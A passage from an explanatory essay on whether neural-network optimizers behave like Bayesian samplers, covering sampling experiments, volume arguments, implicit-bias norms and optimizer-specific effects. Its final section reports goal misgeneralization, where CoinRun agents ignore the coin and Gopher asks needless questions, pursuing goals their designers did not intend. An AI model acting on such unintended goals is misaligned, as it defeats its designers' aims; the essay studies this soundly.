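| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |

With all four optimizers, the functions that the posterior favored were generally those that training reached most often. But Adam and AdaGrad gave very similar probabilities to individual functions, as did RMSProp and Adadelta, while optimizers from different pairs matched less well. The Gaussian process cannot be responsible for this, because the pairing also appeared when Mingard and colleagues compared the optimizers' frequencies directly with each other.

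Stopping training too early does not explain the difference between optimizers either. Longer training generally brought the probabilities closer to the posterior, but it changed them less than switching optimizers did. After 64 more epochs, Adam still made 1.7 times as many errors as RMSProp.

The pairs do not follow the update rules in any obvious way. RMSProp is close to Adam without momentum, so one might have expected those two to match. Their settings may matter more, since Adam's results depended strongly on the batch size:

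| Adam's batch size | Learning rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times higher | 2.14% |

With a batch size of 32, Adam produced each function about as often as RMSProp did with a batch size of 128. Raising the learning rate at a batch size of 512 made Adam's most likely functions about as common as they were at 128. With squared-error loss the trend reversed, and larger batches gave lower error.

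Mingard and colleagues mostly used default settings and did not tune each optimizer separately, and they warn against concluding that RMSProp is better in general. On the 100 test images, Adam and RMSProp differ by an average of about 1.2 mistakes per network. The many training runs make that average precise for these images, but a different set of 100 could give a different gap.

### The basin-volume argument

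Mingard and colleagues offer an explanation, based on volumes in weight space, for why an optimizer that follows gradients would reach functions in proportions similar to those of random sampling. A function's basin volume is the share of weight space that computes it, which is its prior probability. The optimizer distribution depends instead on the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at that function. Most of those starting weights compute some other function that does not fit the data.

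The two regions can differ in size, but a function with a much larger volume will probably also have a larger basin of attraction. Suppose function A has a posterior probability of 10⁻¹ and function B has 10⁻⁹. An optimizer that favored B by a factor of 1,000 would still reach A 100,000 times as often as B. If A were only twice as likely as B under the posterior, the same optimizer would reach B 500 times as often as A.

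The argument therefore needs a strongly biased prior, one that gives functions vastly different probabilities. We can make this more exact by supposing that the optimizer multiplies each function's probability by a factor unrelated to its volume. Let $s_V$ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the volume, and $s_D$ that of the logarithm of the optimizer's factor. The correlation between the logarithms of the two probabilities is then

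$$r=\frac{s_V}{\sqrt{s_V^2+s_D^2}}.$$

If the optimizer typically changes probabilities by a factor of ten, $s_D$ is one order of magnitude. The correlation is then 0.995 if the volumes vary by ten orders of magnitude, and 0.45 if they vary by half an order of magnitude. The correlation can therefore be near 1 even when the optimizer makes some functions ten times as likely as others with the same volume.

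The bias must also be strong enough to outweigh the number of inaccurate functions. There are 100 ways to get one of 100 test images wrong, but 17 trillion ways to get ten wrong. If each error divides a function's probability by r, the average number of errors is 100/(r + 1), which is about nine for r = 10 and about one for r = 100.

Mingard and colleagues present the argument as a heuristic and do not expect it to hold for every kind of learner. They compare it to evolution, where a search through genetic sequences tends to find first the RNA structures that many sequences produce.

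For linear regression, Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights gives exact samples from the posterior. The two-weight model with input (2, 1) and target 5 shows why. Gradient descent leaves the component of the weights along (1, −2), perpendicular to the input, at its random starting value. The posterior, which restricts the random weights to those that fit the example, has the same distribution for this component, because perpendicular components of a Gaussian with equal variances are independent. Sign descent changes this component, so its solutions center on (5/3, 5/3), while those of gradient descent and the posterior center on (2, 1).

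Outside such simple models, the match is only approximate. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) compared SGD with an approximate posterior for many small networks trained on a toy data set. SGD gave one cluster of solutions more probability than the posterior did. The distributions agreed almost entirely after tempering, which rescales SGD's probabilities, but the paper chose the strength of the rescaling by comparing several values with the SGD results. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the claim that training draws exact samples from the posterior as unrealistically strong.

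To see what happens when the bias is weaker, Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. They used squared error and 50 test images. The optimizer found functions that held 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but 75.7% of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. The optimizer was almost certainly SGD, because the appendix describes the run that way, although the caption in the main text mentions both SGD and Adam.

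With noisy labels, the SGD networks mislabelled 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. With clean labels and the same test images, the error was 2.6% for SGD and 3.2% for the posterior. A weaker bias could explain SGD's higher error on the noisy data, because it would give the optimizer more influence over which function is learned. But random labels also take longer to learn, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the weaker bias from that of the extra training.

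### Random weights that fit the data

If a strongly biased prior is enough to produce accurate networks, methods that don't use gradients should be able to find them. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested several such methods in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. With small training sets, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new data as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis, the idea that weights that fit the training data and generalize well take up far more volume than weights that fit it but don't generalize well.

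Chiang and colleagues' most direct method, guess and check, samples exactly from the posterior by generating random networks and keeping only those that fit the training data. It is feasible only for small training sets. Coin flips would match 32 binary labels about once in 4 billion attempts. For larger training sets, they used methods that make small changes to the current weights and keep the changes that lower the loss. They acknowledge in slides for a talk that these larger experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Such a search does not sample weights at random, so it can have its own implicit bias.

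Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison between SGD and guess and check depends on the size of SGD's starting weights. They used each method to generate 2,000 networks that correctly labelled 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%.

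Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once SGD gets the labels right, the loss is already close to zero and the gradients are too small to change the network much further. The scale of the starting weights does not affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number does not change the labels these networks assign.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. They ended up about as accurate as networks trained with SGD from ordinary random weights. SGD therefore moves away from typical solutions toward better ones, which must take up only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data.

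This result seems to contradict the close match that Mingard and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 epochs, while Mingard and colleagues usually stopped as soon as the network fitted the data. Longer training lets SGD increase the margin, and Peleg and Hein found larger margins in the SGD networks. Training time does not explain the whole difference, because after a single epoch the SGD networks had margins similar to those of guess and check networks but were still more accurate than random networks with the same loss, after normalizing for the scale of the outputs.

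To help separate the effect of SGD from that of the architecture, Peleg and Hein made three kinds of network wider or deeper, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR10. Wider networks were more accurate when trained with SGD, but width made almost no difference to the accuracy of guess and check. Width also didn't change the chance that a random network fits the data, so they attribute the improvement to SGD. Greater depth reduced accuracy for guess and check, and either reduced it or made no difference for SGD. They attribute this to the architecture, and add that depth may well help when there is more data.

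Chiang and colleagues reported that, among networks found by guess and check, wider ones were more accurate at the same normalized loss. Peleg and Hein show that this result depends on how the outputs are normalized. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, which is hard to compare across widths. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, wider networks were less accurate at the same loss.

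*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a similar result about width for matrix factorization, a simpler model that is a product of several matrices. Guess and check generalizes worse as the matrices become wider, and gradient descent does better than guess and check when they are wide. Guess and check improves with depth in this model, unlike in the experiments by Peleg and Hein.

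### The effect of more training data

Other experiments have found that typical solutions do better on test data than trained ones. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), the most common kind of solution in a small network had much higher test accuracy than a typical trained network. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites similar results by Yang and colleagues, in which the most common test performance for many models with low training loss was at least as good as that of well-tuned SGD.

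Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explains the conflict, because Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues used many more. They studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, with all ten classes. Guess and check would be hopeless here. Instead, they limited every weight to +1 or −1 and used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to estimate how many settings of the weights give each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Call this number g(A, Q). The algorithm works as follows:

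1. Start with the same estimate of g for every combination.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), so that the search tends to move toward combinations that seem rare.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor above 1, which discourages further visits.
5. When the search has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and continue.

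By the end, the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. At perfect training accuracy, the value of Q with the largest estimate is the test accuracy that random sampling would most likely give. The longest runs took more than three weeks.

Pakman and colleagues compared this value with the accuracy of networks trained with gradient-based methods. They label these results GD and SGD, but both used Adam, GD with the full training set at each step and SGD with small batches. Here are the full-batch results for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. The last column gives the error rate of random sampling divided by that of Adam.

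| Data set | Training images | Random sampling | Adam | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Adam's lead on MNIST fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5, and on Fashion-MNIST from 27 to 9. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. The lead shrank in all 12 comparisons (three networks, two data sets and two batch sizes) as the data grew from 30 to 300 images, but it grew in four of them from 300 to 600 images.

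The conclusion also depends on how one measures the advantage. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of error rates fell between 30 and 600 images on Fashion-MNIST but rose on MNIST, and the same was true of the deeper and wider networks with full-batch training. At 600 images, random sampling still made more than twice as many errors as Adam on MNIST with the basic network. These results also cover only accuracy, so they do not show whether random sampling and Adam find the same functions, which Mingard and colleagues did test.

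### A theorem about random solutions

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random solutions can generalize well. They consider all ReLU networks of width W and depth D whose weights lie in a fixed range and which fit n training examples to within a small tolerance. If a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, computes the target function closely enough, then a network drawn uniformly from this set will probably have an error rate of at most about

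$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The proof compares two volumes, and we can outline it in three steps:

1. The large network can contain a copy of the small one. The copy restricts only the weights that feed its own w units in each layer, about wWD weights in total, and the rest are free. If each restricted weight must lie in a fraction 1/q of its range, the copies fill at least about $q^{-wWD}$ of the space of weights.
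2. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability $(1-t)^n$, which is at most $e^{-tn}$. Networks that are at least this inaccurate but still fit the data therefore fill, on average, at most $e^{-tn}$ of the space.
3. Once tn is well above wWD log q, the copies take up far more volume than the inaccurate networks, so a random solution is unlikely to have an error rate above t.

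The factor d appears because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper copy needs more precise weights. For a network with W = 1,000 and D = 10 that contains a copy of width 5, the restriction applies to about 50,000 of the roughly 9 million weights. The bound still grows with the large network's width and depth, and its constants and logarithmic terms raise the amount of data it requires.

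The theorem also covers wrong labels, which the random network must fit. The proof adds a small set of units to the copy. These units produce a narrow spike at each mislabeled example and leave the function almost unchanged elsewhere. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the depth grows suitably with the data, the error bound is roughly Wε, where W is the network's width. For a width of 1,000, the bound reaches about 1 once one label in a thousand is wrong, so it no longer guarantees anything.

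## Whether one prior can account for optimizer differences

The Bayesian account makes a strict prediction about any two optimizers. The posterior $P_B(f\mid S)$ does not depend on the optimizer, so if every optimizer sampled from it, then

$$P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f\mid S)=P_{\mathrm{Adam}}(f\mid S)=P_{\mathrm{Muon}}(f\mid S)=P_B(f\mid S)$$

for every function f. Any difference between two optimizers therefore counts against the prediction. Suppose one optimizer mislabels an image in 24% of runs and another does so in 8%. Whatever the posterior probability of this mistake, at least one of the optimizers is 8 percentage points or more away from it.

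Choosing a different distribution of starting weights would not help much to explain the differences between optimizers. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which any reasonable distribution gave ReLU networks much the same prior over functions.

The exact prediction is false, since Mingard and colleagues themselves found that Adam made about twice as many errors on digits as RMSProp. They claim only that the posterior is approximately right. This claim might fit the evidence if the differences between optimizers are small, if they appear mainly in cases the sampling experiments did not cover, or if each optimizer has its own prior.

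### Small differences on a logarithmic scale

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the posterior determines the optimizer distribution to first order, and that the choice of optimizer has second-order effects. They compare the two distributions on a logarithmic scale because the probabilities vary so much. In their main experiment, the average function that fits the training digits has a posterior probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

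A match can look close on this scale even if the usual outcome of training has changed. Suppose two functions have nearly all the probability:

| Function | Posterior | Optimizer | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

Random sampling returns A more often than B, but the optimizer returns B in 19 runs out of 20. This difference looks small on a logarithmic plot. If the plot is 15 cm wide and covers 30 orders of magnitude, A is about 5 mm from where exact agreement would put it, and B about 2 mm. If the optimizer also matched the posterior on 28 rarer functions, with probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and so on down to 10⁻³⁰, the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities would be above 0.999.

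A reversal this large would have been easier to see in the plots of sampled frequencies by Mingard and colleagues. With a million runs, and with functions that came up fewer than ten times placed on the axes, each plot covers about five orders of magnitude. Function A would be off by a fifth of the plot's width. A reversal between two functions that differ by a factor of two or three would still be hard to notice.

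The choice of optimizer matters more when the most probable functions have similar probabilities. In one experiment on images of clothing, Mingard and colleagues used a convolutional network with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch. One function had a probability above 99% under both the posterior and SGD. An optimizer would have to change the odds about a hundredfold to make another function the usual outcome. On the digits, no function is so dominant, and a much smaller change in the odds could make a different one the most likely.

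Mingard and colleagues distinguish two questions about generalization. One is why large networks generalize at all, given that most functions that fit the training data do badly on new inputs. The other is how tuning the architecture and settings can improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well. They answer the first with the prior and treat optimizer effects as part of the second.

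This distinction fits their results on accuracy. Labeling 100 images from two classes at random would produce about 50 mistakes, while the trained networks made between one and three on average. Switching from Adam to RMSProp removed about one mistake, which is small compared with the improvement shared by all the optimizers. The prior also helps answer the second question. Adding max-pooling made the most accurate function more likely both under the posterior and when training with Adam.

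But the second question can be the important one for someone who wants to know which function a network learned, because equally accurate functions can follow different rules.

### Functions that differ outside the test images

When each training digit has an extra pixel that reveals its label, a network can learn to use either the digit's shape or the pixel. Both rules correctly label any new image whose pixel matches its digit. Suppose the posterior gives each rule a probability of one half, while SGD learns the shape in 95% of runs and Muon in 20%. If the experiment records only the labels of 100 images with matching pixels, the posterior, SGD and Muon look identical, because every run labels all 100 correctly. On images where the pixel contradicts the shape, SGD and Muon would usually label the images differently.

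The sampling experiments could not detect this kind of difference, because Mingard and colleagues took their test images from the same collections as the training images. A sample of 100 images can also miss differences on ordinary inputs. Two functions that disagree on 1% of images have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of agreeing on all 100 images in a random sample.

Using many more test images is impractical. Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the test set would require squaring the number of runs, turning a million runs into a trillion.

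Researchers could repeat the experiment with a different set of 100 images, half of which have a pixel that contradicts the digit. The Gaussian process gives probabilities for the labels of any inputs, so the experiment would show whether the posterior predicts how networks trained with SGD, Adam or Muon label those images.

This explanation allows both sets of results to be correct, but only by limiting the Bayesian claim to ordinary inputs. The posterior also makes predictions about shifted inputs, and if two optimizers lead to different behavior on those inputs, its predictions cannot match both. The explanation also does not cover the gap between Adam and RMSProp, which appeared on ordinary digits.

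### The effect of early stopping

The sampling experiments usually stopped training at the first fit, while the max-margin theorems describe training that never ends.

We can calculate the effect for the classifier with two weights and a single training point, (2, 1), labeled +1. We assume the starting weights are Gaussian with equal variances. The posterior keeps the random weights that label this point correctly, so their direction is equally likely to fall anywhere in a half circle centered on the direction of (2, 1). About 54% of these classifiers give the new input (1, −1.5) a positive label.

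Now suppose each optimizer takes very small steps and stops as soon as the training point has the right label. Half of the starting weights already label it correctly, so those runs stop almost immediately and match the posterior. For the other half, GD moves the weights along (2, 1) and sign descent along (1, 1) until the training point just crosses the boundary.

| Method | New input positive, stopping at first fit | New input positive, unlimited training |
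|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 54% | 54% |
| GD | 52% | 100% |
| Sign descent | 47% | 0% |

When the model first fits the training data, the three methods are within seven percentage points of one another. With unlimited training, each optimizer always ends at one classifier, whatever its starting weights, while the posterior still includes every direction that gives the right label. So for the same model, the posterior can be a good approximation early in training and fail completely in the limit.

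Real networks may behave differently. Mingard and colleagues found that training for 64 more epochs generally brought the optimizers closer to the posterior. This is some evidence against the idea that further training drives them apart, although 64 epochs may be far too few to approach the limit.

*Almost Bayesian* models the long-run behavior of plain SGD as diffusion through a porous material. If SGD settles into a steady state in some region of weight space, the theory predicts a tempered posterior, adjusted for how accessible different weights are. Another update rule might make different weights accessible, so this adjustment could depend on the optimizer. The theory does not cover the example above, where the weights grow forever and never reach a steady state.

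### A prior for each optimizer

Alternatively, each optimizer $A$ might sample from its own posterior, based on a prior $Q_A$ that depends on both the network and the update rule. The optimizers could then differ even though each behaved like a Bayesian sampler. We derived the test below ourselves, including the examples with norms and with Adam, and it is not a published result.

With the same likelihood as before, any function f that fits the training set S has the probability

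$$P_A(f\mid S)=\frac{Q_A(f)}{\sum_{h\ \text{fits}\ S}Q_A(h)}.$$

If g also fits S, the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{P_A(f\mid S)}{P_A(g\mid S)}=\frac{Q_A(f)}{Q_A(g)}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain S, so an optimizer with a fixed prior must give f and g the same ratio of probabilities on every training set that both functions fit.

Suppose an optimizer reaches functions f, g and h in 50%, 30% and 20% of runs. If researchers add a training example that only h gets wrong, then under a fixed prior the shares must become 62.5%, 37.5% and zero. If f and g instead come up in 30% and 70% of runs, no fixed prior can explain both results. Another optimizer may have quite different shares, but under a fixed prior the ratios between the shares of functions that still fit the data must also stay constant.

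Researchers could apply this test without knowing the networks' complete functions:

1. Train many networks on S and keep only those that happen to label some extra examples correctly.
2. Train a second group on S and the extra examples together.
3. Compare how often each string of test labels appears in the two groups.

Under any fixed prior, sampling networks from the posterior and discarding those that get an extra example wrong gives the same distribution as including that example in the likelihood.

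The strictest version of the idea can be ruled out without an experiment. With no training examples, every function fits, so training stops before any optimizer changes the starting weights. Every optimizer then returns each function with its probability under the network's ordinary prior, P(f). If the ratios also had to hold for this empty training set, every $Q_A$ would equal P, and all the optimizers would again share one posterior. Optimizers can therefore have separate priors only if we restrict the claim to training sets that random networks rarely fit.

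### Norms as priors

The max-margin theorems give cases in which separate priors do work. Suppose the weights w of a linear model have a prior density proportional to

$$e^{-c\|w\|},$$

where c is positive. Among the weights that fit the data, the density is highest where the norm is smallest. The minimum-norm solution is therefore the most probable choice, and if it is unique, nearly all the posterior probability gathers around it as c grows.

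In the squared-error example with input (2, 1) and target 5, GD stops at (2, 1) and sign descent at (5/3, 5/3). Consider a prior over weights with density proportional to exp(−c‖w‖), with c = 10. If the norm is Euclidean, GD's solution is the most probable of the weights that fit the example, with 3.4 times the density of sign descent's. If it is the max-norm, sign descent's solution is the most probable, with 28 times the density of GD's.

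An optimizer that always minimizes a fixed norm passes the constant-ratio test. If f has a smaller norm than g, the optimizer will never return g on a training set that f also fits.

Classifiers need a stricter definition of fitting than correct labels, because shrinking all the weights brings the norm arbitrarily close to zero without changing any label. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the limits of training as the smallest-norm weights for which the correct class scores at least 1 higher than every other class on each training example. With this definition, full-batch Adam, exact Muon and row-normalized GD (whose norm is the length of the longest row) each approach the most probable classifiers under their own prior, but only as training continues indefinitely.

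### When the norm depends on the data

Adam with one example per step is different, because the norm in its max-margin problem depends on the training data. We can show that it fails the test using AdamProxy, the simplified version of this algorithm that Baek and colleagues analyzed. Consider two training sets, each with two examples of label +1. This table gives the resulting weights, scaled so that the training examples have a score of 1:

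| Training inputs | AdamProxy | GD and full-batch Adam |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) | (0.293, 0.293, 0.414) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| (1.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1.5, 1) | (0.321, 0.321, 0.359) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |

By symmetry, the two examples in each set always have equal influence, so the total gradient points along (2, 2, 2) for both sets. AdamProxy divides each coordinate of the total gradient by the square root of the sum of the two examples' squared gradients in that coordinate. These roots are proportional to (2, 2, 1.41) for the first set and (1.58, 1.58, 1.41) for the second, so AdamProxy's update directions differ between the sets.

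Both AdamProxy solutions give a score of exactly 1 to all four inputs. A fixed prior that made the first solution more probable than the second on one training set would also make it more probable on the other, but AdamProxy switches to the second solution there. The switch changes predictions, since the two solutions give opposite labels to the input (1, 1, −1.6).

The problem also arises with non-adaptive methods such as gradient descent. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) studies gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a single ReLU neuron with three weights. In one example, the training inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For any positive γ, the weights that fit perfectly are (5, −1, s) with any s ≤ 1.

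Changing γ does not change which functions fit the data, so it should have no effect under any fixed prior. But when GD starts from zero weights, s ends at about −0.04 when γ is 1, −0.11 when γ is 2, and −0.21 when γ is 5. Early in training, the neuron wrongly gives the third input a positive output, and GD lowers the third weight to correct this. The third weight stops changing once the neuron no longer responds to that input, and a larger γ lowers the weight further before then.

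Vardi and Shamir prove that, for a ReLU neuron, if GD's solution minimizes the same function of the weights on every data set where GD reaches zero loss, that function must be constant everywhere except at zero. It therefore cannot be used to choose between solutions. The flat part of the ReLU causes this problem. If the neuron's output always rises with its input, GD ends at the solution closest to the starting weights.

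The Euclidean norm still works as an approximation. For the ReLU neuron, the norm of GD's solution is never more than twice the smallest possible, and in the example above it is less than 0.1% larger. An optimizer can therefore fail the exact test and still behave roughly as if it had a fixed prior.

The same difficulty can arise without a neural network. In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) construct, for any reasonable penalty on the weights, a convex problem where GD's solution is not the best available trade-off between training loss and penalty. They then let the penalty depend on the data distribution, but not on the particular training sample. In one problem, a large set of solutions has the same training loss and the same penalty, and SGD picks among them arbitrarily. Belonging to this set does not guarantee good predictions, yet SGD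 generalizes well, so the penalty cannot explain its success. These problems are artificial, so they do not show that such failures are typical.

A prior that depends on the training set could avoid all these failures, but without further limits it would explain nothing. Vardi and Shamir point out that one could, for example, assign a penalty of 0 to whatever weights GD returns on a given data set and 1 to all others. A useful theory would need a simple rule for how the prior changes with the data. The norm that Baek and colleagues found for AdamProxy is such a rule, but it applies only to a special case.

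Changing how an optimizer handles batches can also restore a fixed norm. Li and colleagues add variance reduction to sign descent, exact Muon and related methods for training linear classifiers on mini-batches. Variance reduction corrects each batch's gradient using a full-data gradient from the start of the current pass. They prove that training then approaches the same maximum margin as full-batch training at any batch size, though more slowly. Without variance reduction or momentum, training on one example per step can lead to a fundamentally different solution.

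### Which functions training can reach

A network's architecture limits which functions it can compute, and Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer, the data and the rest of the training procedure further limit which of those functions it can learn. For example, recurrent networks such as LSTMs can in theory carry out any computation. But gradients can vanish over long sequences, so gradient-based training may never find the weights for some computations.

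A function is unreachable if it has positive posterior probability but the optimizer has zero probability of finding it. If a function never appears in a million training runs, the optimizer's probability of finding it is probably below about three in a million, but it may still be positive. On the digits, the functions that SGD found had almost all of the posterior probability, so random sampling from the posterior would rarely find any unreachable functions either.

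Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimizer designed to favor sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. They start from Power-propagation, an existing method that replaces each weight θ with $\phi|\phi|^{\alpha-1}$, where α is above 1, and trains φ instead. The gradient for φ is tiny when φ is near zero, so training hardly moves the small weights and mostly changes the larger ones. Removing the small weights after training barely reduces accuracy. Pascanu and colleagues argue that an optimizer can produce the same effect in the original network by multiplying each weight's gradient by $|\theta|^\beta$, where β is positive.

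With infinitely small steps, the two versions match when β = 2 − 2/α, apart from a constant that the learning rate can absorb. For α = 2, β is 1, and each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size. The earlier network with score $a^2x_1+b^2x_2$ behaves this way, with $a^2$ and $b^2$ as the weights of a linear model.

Suppose a linear model starts with both weights at 0.0001 and is trained with squared error on the input (2, 1) with target 5. Ordinary GD ends with weights of about (2, 1), while the modified version ends at about (2.49, 0.016). Both runs have the same model, data, starting function and prior P(f), so the prior cannot explain the difference.

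The modified optimizer also makes some functions unreachable. A weight that starts positive slows down as it approaches zero and never becomes negative. If the target were −5, the linear model could fit it with negative weights, but training from this starting point would never reach them.

Pascanu and colleagues do not dispute the objection that a different parameterization of the network might achieve anything an optimizer can, but they argue that changing the optimizer is sometimes easier. Developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model, for example, usually cannot change its architecture but can still choose how to train it. The choice of parameterization also interacts with the choice of optimizer. Power-propagation, a parameterization that slows changes to weights near zero, works much less well with ordinary Adam, which rescales each gradient and so largely cancels the slowdown.

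Pascanu and colleagues experiment with Shampoo, an optimizer that, like Muon, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Unlike Adam, it accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They expect this to prevent weight changes that spread a network's internal signals over more dimensions than it needs. A network that uses fewer dimensions should have more room for later tasks and so forget less.

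In the first experiment, they trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo from the same starting weights, tuning the settings separately for each optimizer and using ten random seeds. To prevent overfitting, they used the test error on each task to decide when to stop training. At the end, the Shampoo networks had the highest average accuracy over the three tasks, and their hidden-layer activations occupied fewer dimensions.

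In the second experiment, a network learned two digits at a time, with one pass through the images of each pair. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it still recognized some of the earlier digits, and its internal signals for different digits were less alike than with Adam.

These results show that the optimizer can affect what a network keeps from earlier training, but they do not test the Bayesian account. The posterior includes only functions that fit the whole training set, and these networks no longer fit the earlier tasks well. The training data also changed between tasks, so from the second task on, each optimizer started from different weights. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution.

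The explanation based on dimensions is also uncertain, because Dragutinović and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the linear network with seven sources and seven destinations. There, SGD used fewer directions in the shared layer than spectral descent did. They measured weights instead of hidden signals, and trained on all the pairs together instead of one task at a time. Either difference could explain the conflict.

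## Whether the optimizer can change a model's goals

Changing the optimizer can change which feature a classifier uses to label images. Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, to take actions that earn reward. The agent may similarly learn different goals, because two goals can lead to the same reward throughout training but different behaviour afterwards.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal its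 designers didn't intend. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would have lost its abilities, which is a different failure.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning. They say a model misgeneralizes its goal if it is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behaviour fits a different task. The model doesn't need to represent a goal internally or desire anything. In one example, they showed the language model Gopher ten sums with two unknown variables each, where the right response was to ask for the values before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

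### From features to goals

Langosco and colleagues expect the outcome to depend mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, which includes the optimizer. The argument that an optimizer could decide between two goals has four steps:

1. Both goals earn full reward in training.
2. Each goal depends on a different feature of what the agent sees, such as the coin or the end of the level.
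3. The optimizer influences which feature the network relies on.
4. When the features separate, the agent pursues the one it relies on.

The CoinRun results support the first two steps. The experiments with competing features support the third step for classifiers, but no one seems to have tested it for agents. That step is harder to test in reinforcement learning because an agent's actions determine what it sees next. Two agents with different optimizers soon train on different data, so a difference in their goals may not come directly from the update rule.

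The fourth step can fail even if the third holds. Suppose an agent uses the two-weight network from earlier, with a core feature of size 2 and a spurious feature of size 4, and walks to whichever object the network scores higher. It is trained on objects with both features, then has to choose between an object with only the core feature and one with only the spurious feature. The core object scores 0.02 and the spurious object 4.98 after GD, compared with 1.67 and 3.33 after sign descent. Both agents choose the spurious object, although GD's agent relies on the spurious feature far more. Their choices differ only if the core feature is stronger than it was in training. If it is three times as strong, the core object scores 5 after sign descent and that agent switches to it, while GD's agent still chooses the spurious object.

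No published experiment on goal misgeneralization appears to have compared optimizers, but the training data and objective are known to affect it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents in simple grid worlds learned more robust goals when training focused on regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible reward, instead of average reward.

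### What the random seed can change

The experiment closest to an optimizer comparison varies only the random seed. It builds on another task from Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents on a simpler version of this maze. Each agent's random seed set its starting weights and training mazes. Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and the agents mostly still navigated well.

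Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the way computers store colour. A yellow pixel has high red and green values and no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either red or green. An agent that learned to use red cannot easily see a green line, so it goes to the gem. To check this, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, but this relationship explained only 56% of the variation, so some agents must have learned something more complicated.

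Because of this variation, comparing optimizers would require measuring the share of agents with each preference. One agent takes about 40 minutes to train on one graphics processor, so training 100 agents with each of three optimizers would take about 200 hours, plus time for tuning. If half the agents preferred the green line with one optimizer, 100 agents per optimizer would usually be enough to detect a shift of 20 percentage points. CoinRun would be a less sensitive test because its agents behaved consistently across seeds, so a moderate effect of the optimizer might not be visible.

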